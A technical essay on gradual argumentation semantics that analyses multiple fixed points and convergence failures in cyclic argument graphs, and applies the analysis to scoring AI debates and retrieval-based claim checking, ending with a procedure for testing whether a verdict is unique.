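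We can find the solutions for any common weight $w$. Write $a$ and $b$ for the strengths in the two groups, so that

$$a=w(1-b)^2,\qquad b=w(1-a)^2.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $a-b=w(a-b)(2-a-b)$, so either $a=b$ or $a+b=2-1/w$. In the second case, substituting back gives $ab=(1/w-1)^2$. For $w=0.95$, the sum is 0.947 and the product is 0.00277, so the strengths are 0.944 and 0.003. For the same $w$, the solution with $a=b$ gives both arguments a strength of 0.373.

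Two different positive numbers with this sum and product exist only if $w$ is above 3/4. The theorem of Leite and Martins guarantees uniqueness only for weights below 1/2, but on this graph it holds up to 3/4. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, more than three votes in favour for every vote against are enough to produce several verdicts. Negative votes therefore don't guarantee a single verdict, since the graph has several at a weight of 0.95, where one vote in twenty is negative.

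An asymmetrical debate can also have more than one solution. Suppose both claims for buying have a weight of 0.95 and both claims for selling have a weight of 0.85. One solution gives 0.945 to buying and 0.003 to selling. Another gives 0.055 to buying and 0.758 to selling, so the side with the lower weights wins. Such a solution exists as long as the weaker side's weights are above about 0.83.

Larger groups make it easier still. With $k$ arguments on each side, there are several solutions once the common weight exceeds

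$$\frac{1}{k+1}\Big(\frac{k+1}{k}\Big)^k,$$

which is 0.59 for groups of three and 0.24 for groups of ten.

Votes on attacks can rule out multiple verdicts. If every attack in the square has support $v$, then $v$ multiplies the opponent's strength in the equations, and the condition for several solutions becomes $vw>3/4$. For example, claims of weight 0.95 have a single verdict if only 75% of voters accept the attacks.

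As another repair, Amgoud and colleagues suggest dividing every weight by the number of arguments in the graph, solving the equations, and multiplying the resulting strengths by the same number. The condition of Leite and Martins then always holds. On the square, all four arguments get a strength of 0.641.

The drawback of this repair is that unrelated arguments can change the ranking in a dispute, as Amgoud and colleagues point out. (Their own example has a misprint, a strength of 0.97 for an argument whose weight is only 0.909.) Suppose all weights are 0.95. One claim has a single unattacked attacker. Another has two attackers, both attacked by the same fifteen unattacked arguments. In this graph of twenty arguments, the second claim is slightly stronger, by 0.907 to 0.905. After a thousand unrelated arguments are added, the first claim is stronger, by 0.949 to 0.948. The repair produces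 its single verdict by weakening attacks, and with this many arguments every attack in the graph has almost no effect.

### Which solution does a program find?

Ordinary updating reaches none of the three solutions on the square. With weights of 0.95, all four strengths fall to 0.002 in the first round, rise to 0.945 in the next, and then keep alternating between about 0.003 and 0.944. These are the strengths of the losing and winning sides in the unequal solutions, where an argument whose attackers have one of the two strengths is updated to the other. The strengths therefore stay fixed when the two sides have different values, but when all four arguments have the same value, they switch to the other one together.

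This generalises to a test for any graph without supports in which every attack runs between two camps, whatever the weights and even if some possible attacks between the camps are missing. Starting from the initial weights, the even rounds fall to a limit $u$ and the odd rounds rise to a limit $l$, as in the convergence proof for the h-categorizer, with $F(u)=l$ and $F(l)=u$. Every fixed point lies between $l$ and $u$. If the updates converge, then $l=u$ and the verdict is unique.

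If they don't converge, we can build a fixed point by taking the first camp's strengths from $u$ and the second camp's from $l$. The first camp's attackers are then at $l$, so its update returns $u$, and the second camp's attackers are at $u$, so its update returns $l$. Swapping $u$ and $l$ gives a second fixed point. In a dispute between two camps, ordinary updating therefore converges exactly when there is only one verdict. When it oscillates, the result is undefined, but the oscillation still gives the best and the worst verdict available to each side.

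Correia and colleagues saw non-convergence as an obstacle. They tested ordinary updating on 9,000 random attack graphs with 10 to 10,000 arguments, many of them much denser than a real debate. It solved 32% within five minutes, and Newton's method solved 65%. Their algorithm, which updates one argument at a time and always uses the newest values, solved all of them in at most about 15 seconds each.

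The order of the list decides which verdict this algorithm returns on the square, as it did for the two certain claims that took turns. The side updated first ends at 0.003 and the other at 0.944. Correia and colleagues knew that, unless the conjecture was true, the solution their algorithm found might not be the only one.

They also claim to prove that it converges from every start, but there is a counterexample with three groups of two arguments, all with weight 0.95, where the first group attacks the second, the second attacks the third, and the third attacks the first. If the program goes through the groups in that order, their strengths after the first sweep are about 0.002, 0.945 and 0.003. After the second they are 0.945, 0.003 and 0.944, and from then on every group alternates between about 0.003 and 0.944. The published proof uses a convergence test for alternating series whose terms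 shrink steadily, but here the terms contain strengths that are still changing. Random graphs rarely have such a regular structure, which may be why the experiment didn't reveal the problem.

### Small differences under quadratic energy

Quadratic energy also has several verdicts on opposing groups, and its equations are just as easy to solve. Suppose there are $k$ arguments on each side, all with weight 1. Each argument's total attack is $k$ times the strength of its opponents, so

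$$a=\frac{1}{1+k^2b^2},\qquad b=\frac{1}{1+k^2a^2}.$$

Clearing the fractions gives $a+k^2ab^2=1$ and $b+k^2a^2b=1$, and subtracting one from the other gives

$$(a-b)(1-k^2ab)=0.$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, then $k^2ab=1$, and the first equation becomes $a+b=1$. Two different numbers with sum 1 and product $1/k^2$ exist only if $k$ is above 2. (With a common weight $w$, the sum is $w$ and the condition is $kw>2$.)

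For groups of three, the unequal solutions are (0.873, 0.127) and (0.127, 0.873). The equal solution satisfies $9x^3+x=1$, which gives $x \approx 0.4045$. Under ordinary updating, all six arguments start at 1, move through 0.1, 0.917, 0.117 and 0.891, and eventually alternate between 0.873 and 0.127.

The continuous version converges to 0.4045 for all six. This fixed point is unstable, even though equal values seem sensible for an evenly balanced dispute. The slope there is −1.19, so by the test from the previous section, a difference between the two groups has an eigenvalue of +1.19 and grows. Lowering the weights of one group from 1 to 0.99 makes that group converge to 0.125 and the other to 0.877. Under the h-categorizer, whose fixed point is always unique, the same change moves the groups only 0.01 apart.

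The lopsided result also takes time to appear. At $t=3$, all six strengths are still near 0.40 and within about 0.02 of each other, so anyone who stops the calculation that early will see what looks like a tie. The gap reaches 0.1 only around $t=9$.

The other formulas differ in how large the opposing groups must be to have several verdicts. The table gives the smallest such groups when all arguments have the same weight and that weight is below 1.

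| Semantics | Arguments per group | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| h-categorizer | never | – |
| DF-QuAD | 2 | above 0.75 |
| Quadratic energy | 3 | above 0.67 |
| MLP-based | 5 | from 0.60 to 0.99 |
| Euler-based | about 47 | near 0.1 |

The Euler-based case has little practical importance, since all the strengths are then close to zero anyway.

### Why the start decides

The standard definition, which Potyka also uses, gives a single verdict only because it starts from the initial weights and so reaches one of several solutions to the equations.

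The initial weights are a reasonable starting point because nothing else is known about the arguments at that stage. When two opposing groups each have a uniform weight, the continuous version also gives a defensible winner. The group with the higher weight starts ahead and stays ahead, because if the two tied, its strength would be rising faster or falling more slowly than the other's. However, the weights are already part of the equations. Using them as the starting point means they also break ties, and no principle about how attacks work justifies that additional role.

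This matters when a program reuses its earlier results. Suppose the three claims for selling have a weight of 1 and the three for buying 0.99, so that selling wins by 0.877 to 0.125 under continuous quadratic energy. Opinion then shifts, raising the weights of the claims for buying to 1 and lowering those for selling to 0.95. Selling still wins, by 0.785 to 0.153, if the program continues from its saved strengths, but buying wins by 0.891 to 0.117 if it starts again from the new weights.

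Both programs have the same graph and weights, and both report a fixed point. The first program's verdict would switch only once the weights for selling had fallen to about 0.90. Its verdict therefore depends on the history of the debate, and a user can't work it out from the current votes alone.

### Rival extensions in Dung's theory

In Dung's theory, it is normal for a dispute to have several outcomes. *On Rejected Arguments and Implicit Conflicts* (Baumann, Dvořák et al., 2016) describes the acceptable sets of arguments, or *extensions*, as alternatives. The *preferred* extensions are the largest sets that can defend themselves against every attack. Two opposing groups of arguments have two preferred extensions, one for each side. The Nixon diamond, which *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (2018) lists among its cyclic graphs, is a well-known example with only two arguments. Nixon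 was a Quaker, so presumably a pacifist, but he was also a Republican, so presumably not a pacifist.

The *grounded* extension is a more cautious option that contains only what follows from unattacked arguments, and it is empty for opposing groups. The three fixed points match these outcomes fairly well, since each preferred extension has a corresponding unequal solution and the undecided outcome corresponds to the equal solution.

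The match is far from exact, though. *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014) has an example with five arguments. $A$ and $B$ attack each other, $B$ also attacks $C$, $C$ attacks $D$, $D$ attacks $F$, and $F$ attacks $C$. The preferred extensions are $\{A\}$ and $\{B,D\}$, and the grounded extension is empty.

Under DF-QuAD with all weights at 1, we can choose any strength $x$ for $B$. Then $A$ has strength $1-x$, $D$ has $1/(2-x)$, and $C$ and $F$ both have $(1-x)/(2-x)$. At $x=1$, $B$ and $D$ have strength 1 and the rest have 0, as in the second extension. At $x=0$, only $A$ has strength 1, and the ring stays undecided at 1/2. Values of $x$ between 0 and 1 give a continuous range of verdicts between the two extensions, which Dung's theory doesn't have.

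If we lower all the weights to 0.99, only one verdict remains, with $A$ and $B$ at 0.497 and $D$ at 0.662. The graph still has two preferred extensions in Dung's theory, which has no weights.

Using a numerical method to find extensions also requires choosing a starting point. *Equilibrium States in Numerical Argumentation Networks* describes a graph in which $W$ and $Z$ attack each other and one set of initial values leads to the extension $\{X,Z\}$. With another set, where $W$ starts at 1 and $Z$ at 0, the procedure returns only $\{X\}$, although $\{X,W\}$ is also an extension. If the initial values already form a preferred extension, the procedure does not change them.

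Dung's theory can summarise several extensions without choosing between them. As Alfano and colleagues recall, an argument is *credulously* accepted if it belongs to at least one extension and *skeptically* accepted if it belongs to all of them. Similarly, we can summarise several graded verdicts by reporting an argument's lowest and highest strength across all solutions.

Some arguments depend very little on which solution we choose. If we add a claim of weight 1 that the stock's price won't move, and all six claims in the quadratic energy example attack it, the new claim is weak in every solution. Its strength is 0.10 in both unequal solutions, where the total attack on it is 3, and 0.145 in the equal solution.

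*Many-valued Argumentation, Conditionals and a Probabilistic Semantics for Gradual Argumentation* (2022) extends this approach by defining a logic for reasoning over a whole set of labellings, such as all those a gradual semantics allows on a graph, instead of picking one.

### A defect or a faithful picture?

A person who wants one number per claim will see several solutions as a defect. Numbers between 0 and 1 can show that a dispute is open, which Dung's sets can do only by leaving arguments out. If both sides have equally good arguments, their strengths should be equal, and nothing in the evidence supports the certainty of a 0.873 to 0.127 verdict. The reasoning behind that verdict is circular, since the claims for buying are strong because the claims for selling are weak, and the claims for selling are weak because the claims for buying are strong.

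On the other reading, the equal verdict is misleading. Two detectives may have rival theories of a crime that each explain all the clues. A reader can believe either theory, but can hardly believe every claim in both at 40%. In the unequal solutions, each theory's claims are rated high or low together. These solutions also show how a community could settle firmly on either theory, and why a small amount of early evidence might decide which.

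The group sizes in the table are a problem for this second reading. Under quadratic energy, two rival claims of weight 1 have a single verdict, 0.682 each. If each side restates its claim twice in other words, the graph has groups of three and three verdicts, although the dispute is no more two-sided than before. Dung's theory gives two preferred extensions with or without the restatements. So a single graded verdict doesn't show that a dispute is one-sided, and several verdicts may only show that the graph contains near-duplicates.

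When the solutions do reflect the dispute, it is safest to report all the extreme ones. For two camps without supports, this takes only two runs of ordinary updating. The first run starts one camp at its initial weights and the other at 0, and the second run does the reverse. Each run converges to the best verdict for the camp that started at its initial weights. If both runs reach the same verdict, it is the only one. In the example with weights of 1 and 0.95, the runs would return 0.891 to 0.117 for buying and 0.785 to 0.153 for selling, so the reader would learn that the votes alone don't settle the matter.

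## What do mutually attacking claims do to the verdict in an AI debate?

In an AI debate, language models argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge decides which made the better case. The judge, a person or another model, often knows less about the subject than the debaters. A program can do part of the judging using a gradual semantics. It turns the transcript into an argument graph, gives every argument an initial weight, and computes each answer's final strength.

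Argument graphs of debates easily acquire cycles. Rival answers exclude each other, so each attacks the other. A rebuttal and the claim it rebuts often attack each other too. If one debater says that a witness was abroad and the other says she was at home, each statement is a reason to doubt the other. Sources and claims can also support each other.

### Systems that build trees

Most published systems that combine language models with gradual semantics build graphs that never contain these cycles. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024), a model writes arguments for and against a claim, and optionally arguments for and against those. The model also assigns the initial weights. DF-QuAD then calculates the claim's strength, and the program labels the claim true if its strength is above 0.5.

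Freedman and colleagues define the argument graph so that no path leads from the claim to any other argument or from an argument back to itself, and every other argument has exactly one path to the claim. The graph is therefore a tree, and one pass is enough to compute the scores. For questions with several possible answers, they suggest generating the candidates and scoring each one separately, which ignores that the answers compete.

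*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) keeps DF-QuAD but uses an even flatter graph. Any number of arguments can attack or support the claim, but nothing attacks or supports those arguments. Training rewards the model for arguments that produce good verdicts under the semantics, and the claim's final strength is converted to "true", "false" or "uncertain". *MArgE* (2025) extends the method of Freedman and colleagues to arguments from several language models. Han and colleagues' debate trees, described earlier, also need only one pass to evaluate.

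Work on language models as judges has also kept to acyclic graphs. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) gave four models the text of debates without the graphs, asked them to rank the arguments, and compared the rankings with those of QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD. The debates came from the jury play *Twelve Angry Men* and from an online collection of arguments for and against various proposals. Sanayei and colleagues chose acyclic graphs because QuAD is certain to converge only on those, and they leave cyclic ones to future work.

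With the best prompts, the average rank correlation (1 would mean identical rankings) was 0.46 on the online debates and 0.35 on the play. The models dated from 2024, so current ones may well do better. A model that reads a transcript always produces a ranking, even where an update function would fail to converge. But the ranking may depend on how the transcript presents the arguments. When Sanayei and colleagues reordered the arguments without changing the graph, agreement between Llama 3 70B and QuAD generally fell.

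### Sources that vouch for their claims

Potyka and Booth study graphs in which cycles are unavoidable, because each source and each of its claims support each other, and contradictory claims attack each other. Sources have weight 0.5 and claims have weight 0, so a claim needs a source to be believed.

Two sources that contradict each other about one fact are enough to make DF-QuAD oscillate. In every round, both sources have the same strength $s$ and both claims have the same strength $c$. Starting from $(s,c)=(0.5,0)$, the values run (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0), (0.5, 0.75), (0.875, 0) and (0.5, 0.875), and eventually alternate between (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). Potyka and Booth describe the same oscillation in their simplest example and observe that the two states can't represent rival opinions. In a sensible opinion, a source and its claim are strong together, but here the source is strongest when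 its claim has strength 0. Under quadratic energy, the same four arguments converge, with both sources at 0.508 and both claims at 0.127.

To see how common the problem is, Potyka and Booth generated 100 random graphs of each size from 10 to 80, where size is the number of sources plus the number of disputed facts. Each source made claims about roughly half the facts and was right with a probability between 50% and 100%. The table gives the share of graphs on which the strengths converged.

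| Semantics | Size 10 | Size 20 | Size 40 | Size 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Quadratic energy | 92% | 94% | 100% | 72% |
| DF-QuAD, aggregate divided by 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DF-QuAD, continuous | 100% | 97% | 89% | 100% |
| Quadratic energy, continuous | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This is a very different picture from the earlier random benchmarks, where nearly all graphs converged. (Edges in those benchmarks seldom run in both directions between the same two arguments.)

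DF-QuAD's oscillation may matter little in disputes where most sources are right, as they were here. From size 20 upwards, in the states where it happened to stop, the true value was at least as strong as its rivals for 97% to 99% of the facts. But this measure counts ties as correct, so a state in which every claim had a strength of 0 would get a perfect score.

*Applying Attribution Explanations in Truth-Discovery Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and Toni, 2024) has since applied methods for explaining an argument's strength to these graphs. These methods assume that the argument has a strength.

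### Evidence that contradicts other evidence

*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to check a claim against retrieved documents. The model labels each of the top five or ten passages as supporting the claim, contradicting it, or irrelevant, and the program drops the irrelevant ones. The model then lists the pairs of passages that support or contradict each other, and the program adds edges in both directions for each pair, which creates cycles in the graph. The claim and all passages have weight 0.5.

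One example is the claim that coffee improves cognitive performance. According to one passage, caffeine speeds up reactions. A second passage supports it, while a third denies that caffeine improves reaction time and suggests it may slow responses under certain conditions. The final scores are 0.52, 0.61 and 0.39 for the three passages and 0.67 for the claim, so the program classifies the claim as true.

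Zhu and colleagues use the continuous version of quadratic energy to improve convergence. Their program takes Runge–Kutta steps of 0.1 and stops at a tolerance of 0.001. They don't give a convergence rate, and none of the other papers in this section reports one for graphs built by language models. The figures in the table above come from randomly generated graphs.

### Why two-way edges settle in continuous time

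We don't need a measured rate for ArgRAG, because a short proof shows that its continuous updates settle. The proof applies to quadratic energy on any component where every edge has a matching edge of the same sign in the opposite direction. It is a standard argument for neural networks with symmetric connections.

Let $G_{ij}$ again be 1 for a support from $j$ to $i$, −1 for an attack and 0 otherwise, so that two-way edges make $G_{ij}=G_{ji}$. Let $f_i(A)$ be the new strength of argument $i$ when its parents inside the component have aggregate $A$. Parents outside the component already have their final strengths, so they only shift $f_i$. If all weights lie strictly between 0 and 1, $f_i$ is strictly increasing and has an inverse. Now define

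$$E=\sum_i\int_0^{s_i}f_i^{-1}(x)\,dx-\frac12\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}\,s_is_j.$$

In continuous time, each strength moves at speed $f_i(A_i)-s_i$, so

$$\frac{dE}{dt}=\sum_i\big(f_i^{-1}(s_i)-A_i\big)\big(f_i(A_i)-s_i\big).$$

If $f_i(A_i)$ is larger than $s_i$, then $A_i$ is larger than $f_i^{-1}(s_i)$, because $f_i$ is increasing. The two brackets therefore never have the same sign, and $E$ falls until all strengths have reached a fixed point. A permanent oscillation would have to bring $E$ back to an earlier value, which is impossible. (If the graph has a continuous line of fixed points, the proof shows only that the strengths approach the line.)

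A similar proof covers ordinary rounds. Write $\Phi_i$ for the integral in $E$ and $s'$ for the strengths one round after $s$. The quantity

$$\sum_i\big(\Phi_i(s_i)+\Phi_i(s_i')\big)-\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}\,s_i's_j$$

never rises from one round to the next, because $\Phi_i$ is convex. It stays constant only if the strengths return to their earlier values after two rounds. Ordinary updating can therefore only settle or approach a swing between two states. This matches what Potyka and Booth saw when quadratic energy failed to converge.

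The continuous result did not apply to the ring of five groups because the ring's attacks all ran in one direction. In a debate where all attacks are mutual, continuous quadratic energy always reaches a verdict, but it might have reached a different one from another starting point.

In ArgRAG, the verdict is guaranteed to be unique if each passage has edges from at most three other passages, because the contraction factor is then 3 × 0.65 × 0.5 ≈ 0.97. Ten passages can easily exceed this limit. If five passages support the claim and four contradict it, the claim would end at 0.60 without edges between passages, reflecting the narrow majority. If every passage also supports the others on its side and attacks those on the other side, the five supporting passages end at 0.97, the four contradicting passages at 0.02 and the claim at 0.98. The same graph has another fixed point in which the four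 contradicting passages prevail and the claim has a strength of 0.04.

### One debate, with and without rebuttals

Suppose two models debate which dish made wedding guests ill, one arguing for the fish and the other for the mayonnaise. The two answers attack each other, and each has weight 0.5. Three arguments, each of weight 0.91, support the fish, and three, each of weight 0.90, support the mayonnaise. For now, nothing attacks these six arguments.

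Under quadratic energy, the aggregate of "fish" is $2.73-m$ and that of "mayonnaise" is $2.70-f$, where $f$ and $m$ are their strengths. The only solution is $f=0.887$ and $m=0.883$. It is unique because each answer has a single parent inside the cycle and the contraction factor is 0.32. Both answers end up strong, although they can't both be right, because each has three supporters that outweigh its one rival. Still, a judge who sees these numbers would rightly conclude that the debate is nearly tied.

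If every argument for the fish attacks every argument for the mayonnaise and vice versa, with the weights unchanged, the arguments form two opposing groups of three. Such groups have several possible verdicts under quadratic energy at these weights. The continuous version takes the arguments for the fish to 0.770 and those for the mayonnaise to 0.142. "Fish" ends at 0.892 and "mayonnaise" at 0.411, so what was nearly a tie is now a clear win for "fish".

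If we swap the weights of the two sides, "mayonnaise" wins by 0.892 to 0.411. If all six arguments have a weight of exactly 0.90, both answers end at 0.614. A difference of about 1% in the weights therefore determines which answer wins and whether the result looks like a tie.

A single mistake in the edges has the same effect. If the program misses one of the nine attacks on the arguments for the fish in the exact tie, the fish side moves slightly ahead and goes on to win. Such mistakes are common. Sanayei and colleagues also had their models reconstruct the attacks and supports from the text. The best average F1 score, which combines missed edges with wrongly added ones, was 0.71 out of 1 on the online debates and 0.59 on the play.

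### What a fixed number of rounds hides

In the debate with rebuttals, ordinary updating never converges. A program that stops after 100 rounds would report 0.422 for "fish" and 0.411 for "mayonnaise", but one that stops after 101 would report 0.892 and 0.884. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would reject both answers after 100 rounds and accept both after 101. Neither pair is a fixed point, and neither is evidence that the graph has a verdict for each side.

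Potyka and Booth also set a limit of 100 rounds, but they then run two more. They divide the change in strengths after the first extra round by the change after both. A very large ratio suggests that the strengths return to the same state every second round. This test takes little computation, but it doesn't always distinguish a permanent oscillation from one that dies out slowly. Two rivals of weight 0.99 under DF-QuAD have a ratio of 100, yet they converge after hundreds of rounds. Potyka and Booth therefore reran DF-QuAD with a limit of 10,000 rounds and got the same share of convergent graphs.

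The same ratio can help identify unfinished runs. The continuous version of DF-QuAD missed the limit on up to 14% of the graphs of a given size, and the smallest ratio among these runs was 0.5. Strengths that drift steadily in one direction give a ratio of 0.5, so at least some of these runs probably needed more time.

Stopping when the strengths barely change can also mislead. If the arguments for the fish have a weight of 0.9001 and those for the mayonnaise 0.9, the strengths first approach the tie, where the gap between the two sides grows by only about 15% per unit of time. A program with a tolerance of 0.001 would stop there and report 0.614 for both answers, while a longer run would end at 0.886 for the fish and 0.418 for the mayonnaise.

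### A procedure for checking a verdict

The following checks need only a few runs, which take milliseconds on graphs as small as a typical debate.

1. **Find the cycles.** Standard algorithms split a graph into its strongly connected components in time proportional to its size. Arguments outside every cycle need one calculation each, once their parents are final.
2. **Apply the in-degree bound inside each component.** For quadratic energy, multiply 0.65 by the larger of $w$ and $1-w$ and by the number of parents inside the component. If the result is below 1 for every argument, the component has one verdict and needs no further checks on this point.
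3. **Compare full and reduced steps.** Run ordinary rounds, then the continuous version with a step of 0.1 and again with 0.05. If the two continuous runs settle on the same strengths while the rounds swing, the swing comes from the step size. If they differ, halve the step again.
4. **Restart from several points.** For two camps that only attack each other, start one camp at its weights and the other at 0, and then do the reverse. Other graphs need random starts, which can miss a verdict. If one start in ten leads to it, twenty random starts still have a 12% chance of missing it.
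5. **Perturb the inputs.** Change the weights by as much as a second estimate might plausibly differ, favouring each side in turn. Remove or reverse any edge about which the language model was unsure.
6. **Report what the runs agree on.** If they all agree, give the strength. If they settle in different places, give the separate verdicts or a range. If the strengths keep moving even with small steps, report "undefined".

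Applied to the wedding debate, the checks give these results, with "fish" first in each pair of strengths.

| Check | Without rebuttals | With rebuttals |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction factor, the two answers | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Contraction factor, the six arguments | not in a cycle | 1.77 |
| Ordinary rounds | 0.887, 0.883 | alternate between 0.422, 0.411 and 0.892, 0.884 |
| Continuous, from the initial weights | 0.887, 0.883 | 0.892, 0.411 |
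| Continuous, from a start that favours mayonnaise | 0.887, 0.883 | 0.422, 0.884 |
| Continuous, with the two sides' weights swapped | 0.883, 0.887 | 0.411, 0.892 |

In the debate with rebuttals, "fish" ranges from 0.42 to 0.89 and "mayonnaise" from 0.41 to 0.88. A program should print the two verdicts as pairs, because the ranges alone don't show that only one answer can be strong at a time. Both ranges include the 0.5 threshold, so the program shouldn't call either answer true or false.

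Passing the restart test doesn't prove that a verdict is unique, except in the case of two camps without supports.

### What do we lose by forbidding cycles?

A tree avoids this work and suits some tasks well. Checking a single claim against a list of reasons, for example, may not require cycles. In a debate, though, both ways of removing the cycles have drawbacks.

If we score each answer in its own tree, as Freedman and colleagues propose for questions with several answers, the scores no longer reflect the contradiction between the arguments. Under quadratic energy, "fish" then gets 0.941 and "mayonnaise" gets 0.940, so both count as true at a threshold of 0.5. We can still pick a winner by choosing the higher score.

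The other way is to let arguments attack only earlier ones, which favors whoever speaks last. Suppose two debaters keep repeating claims of weight 0.9 against each other, and the program adds each turn as a new argument attacking the one before. Under DF-QuAD, the opening claim has strength 0.09 after one reply, 0.819 after the answer to that reply, and 0.163 after the next one. Ordinary updating on the two-claim cycle, whose fixed point is 0.474, gives the same values in successive rounds. The tree therefore reproduces the cycle's oscillation and stops it at the last turn.

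ArgRAG provides some evidence that cycles carry useful information. Zhu and colleagues compared their full graphs with an acyclic version that keeps only the edges from passages to the claim. The full graphs were consistently more accurate, especially on a set of political claims with misleading and contradictory evidence from Reddit. The full graphs' accuracy also varied more when the researchers reworded the prompts, probably because the model had more edges to get right. The instability of opposing groups may have contributed, but the experiment didn't test for it.

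A semantics that converges on every graph would allow cycles, but it limits how much arguments can change one another's strength. For a debate, restricting only the cycles that cause problems may be enough. Rival answers can safely attack one another under quadratic energy. At weight 0.5, up to four can all do so and still have a single verdict. The dense rebuttals among their supporting arguments need more care. Before adding those rebuttals, a program could merge arguments that restate each other, so that a debater can't use repetition to turn a dispute between two claims into one between opposing groups.
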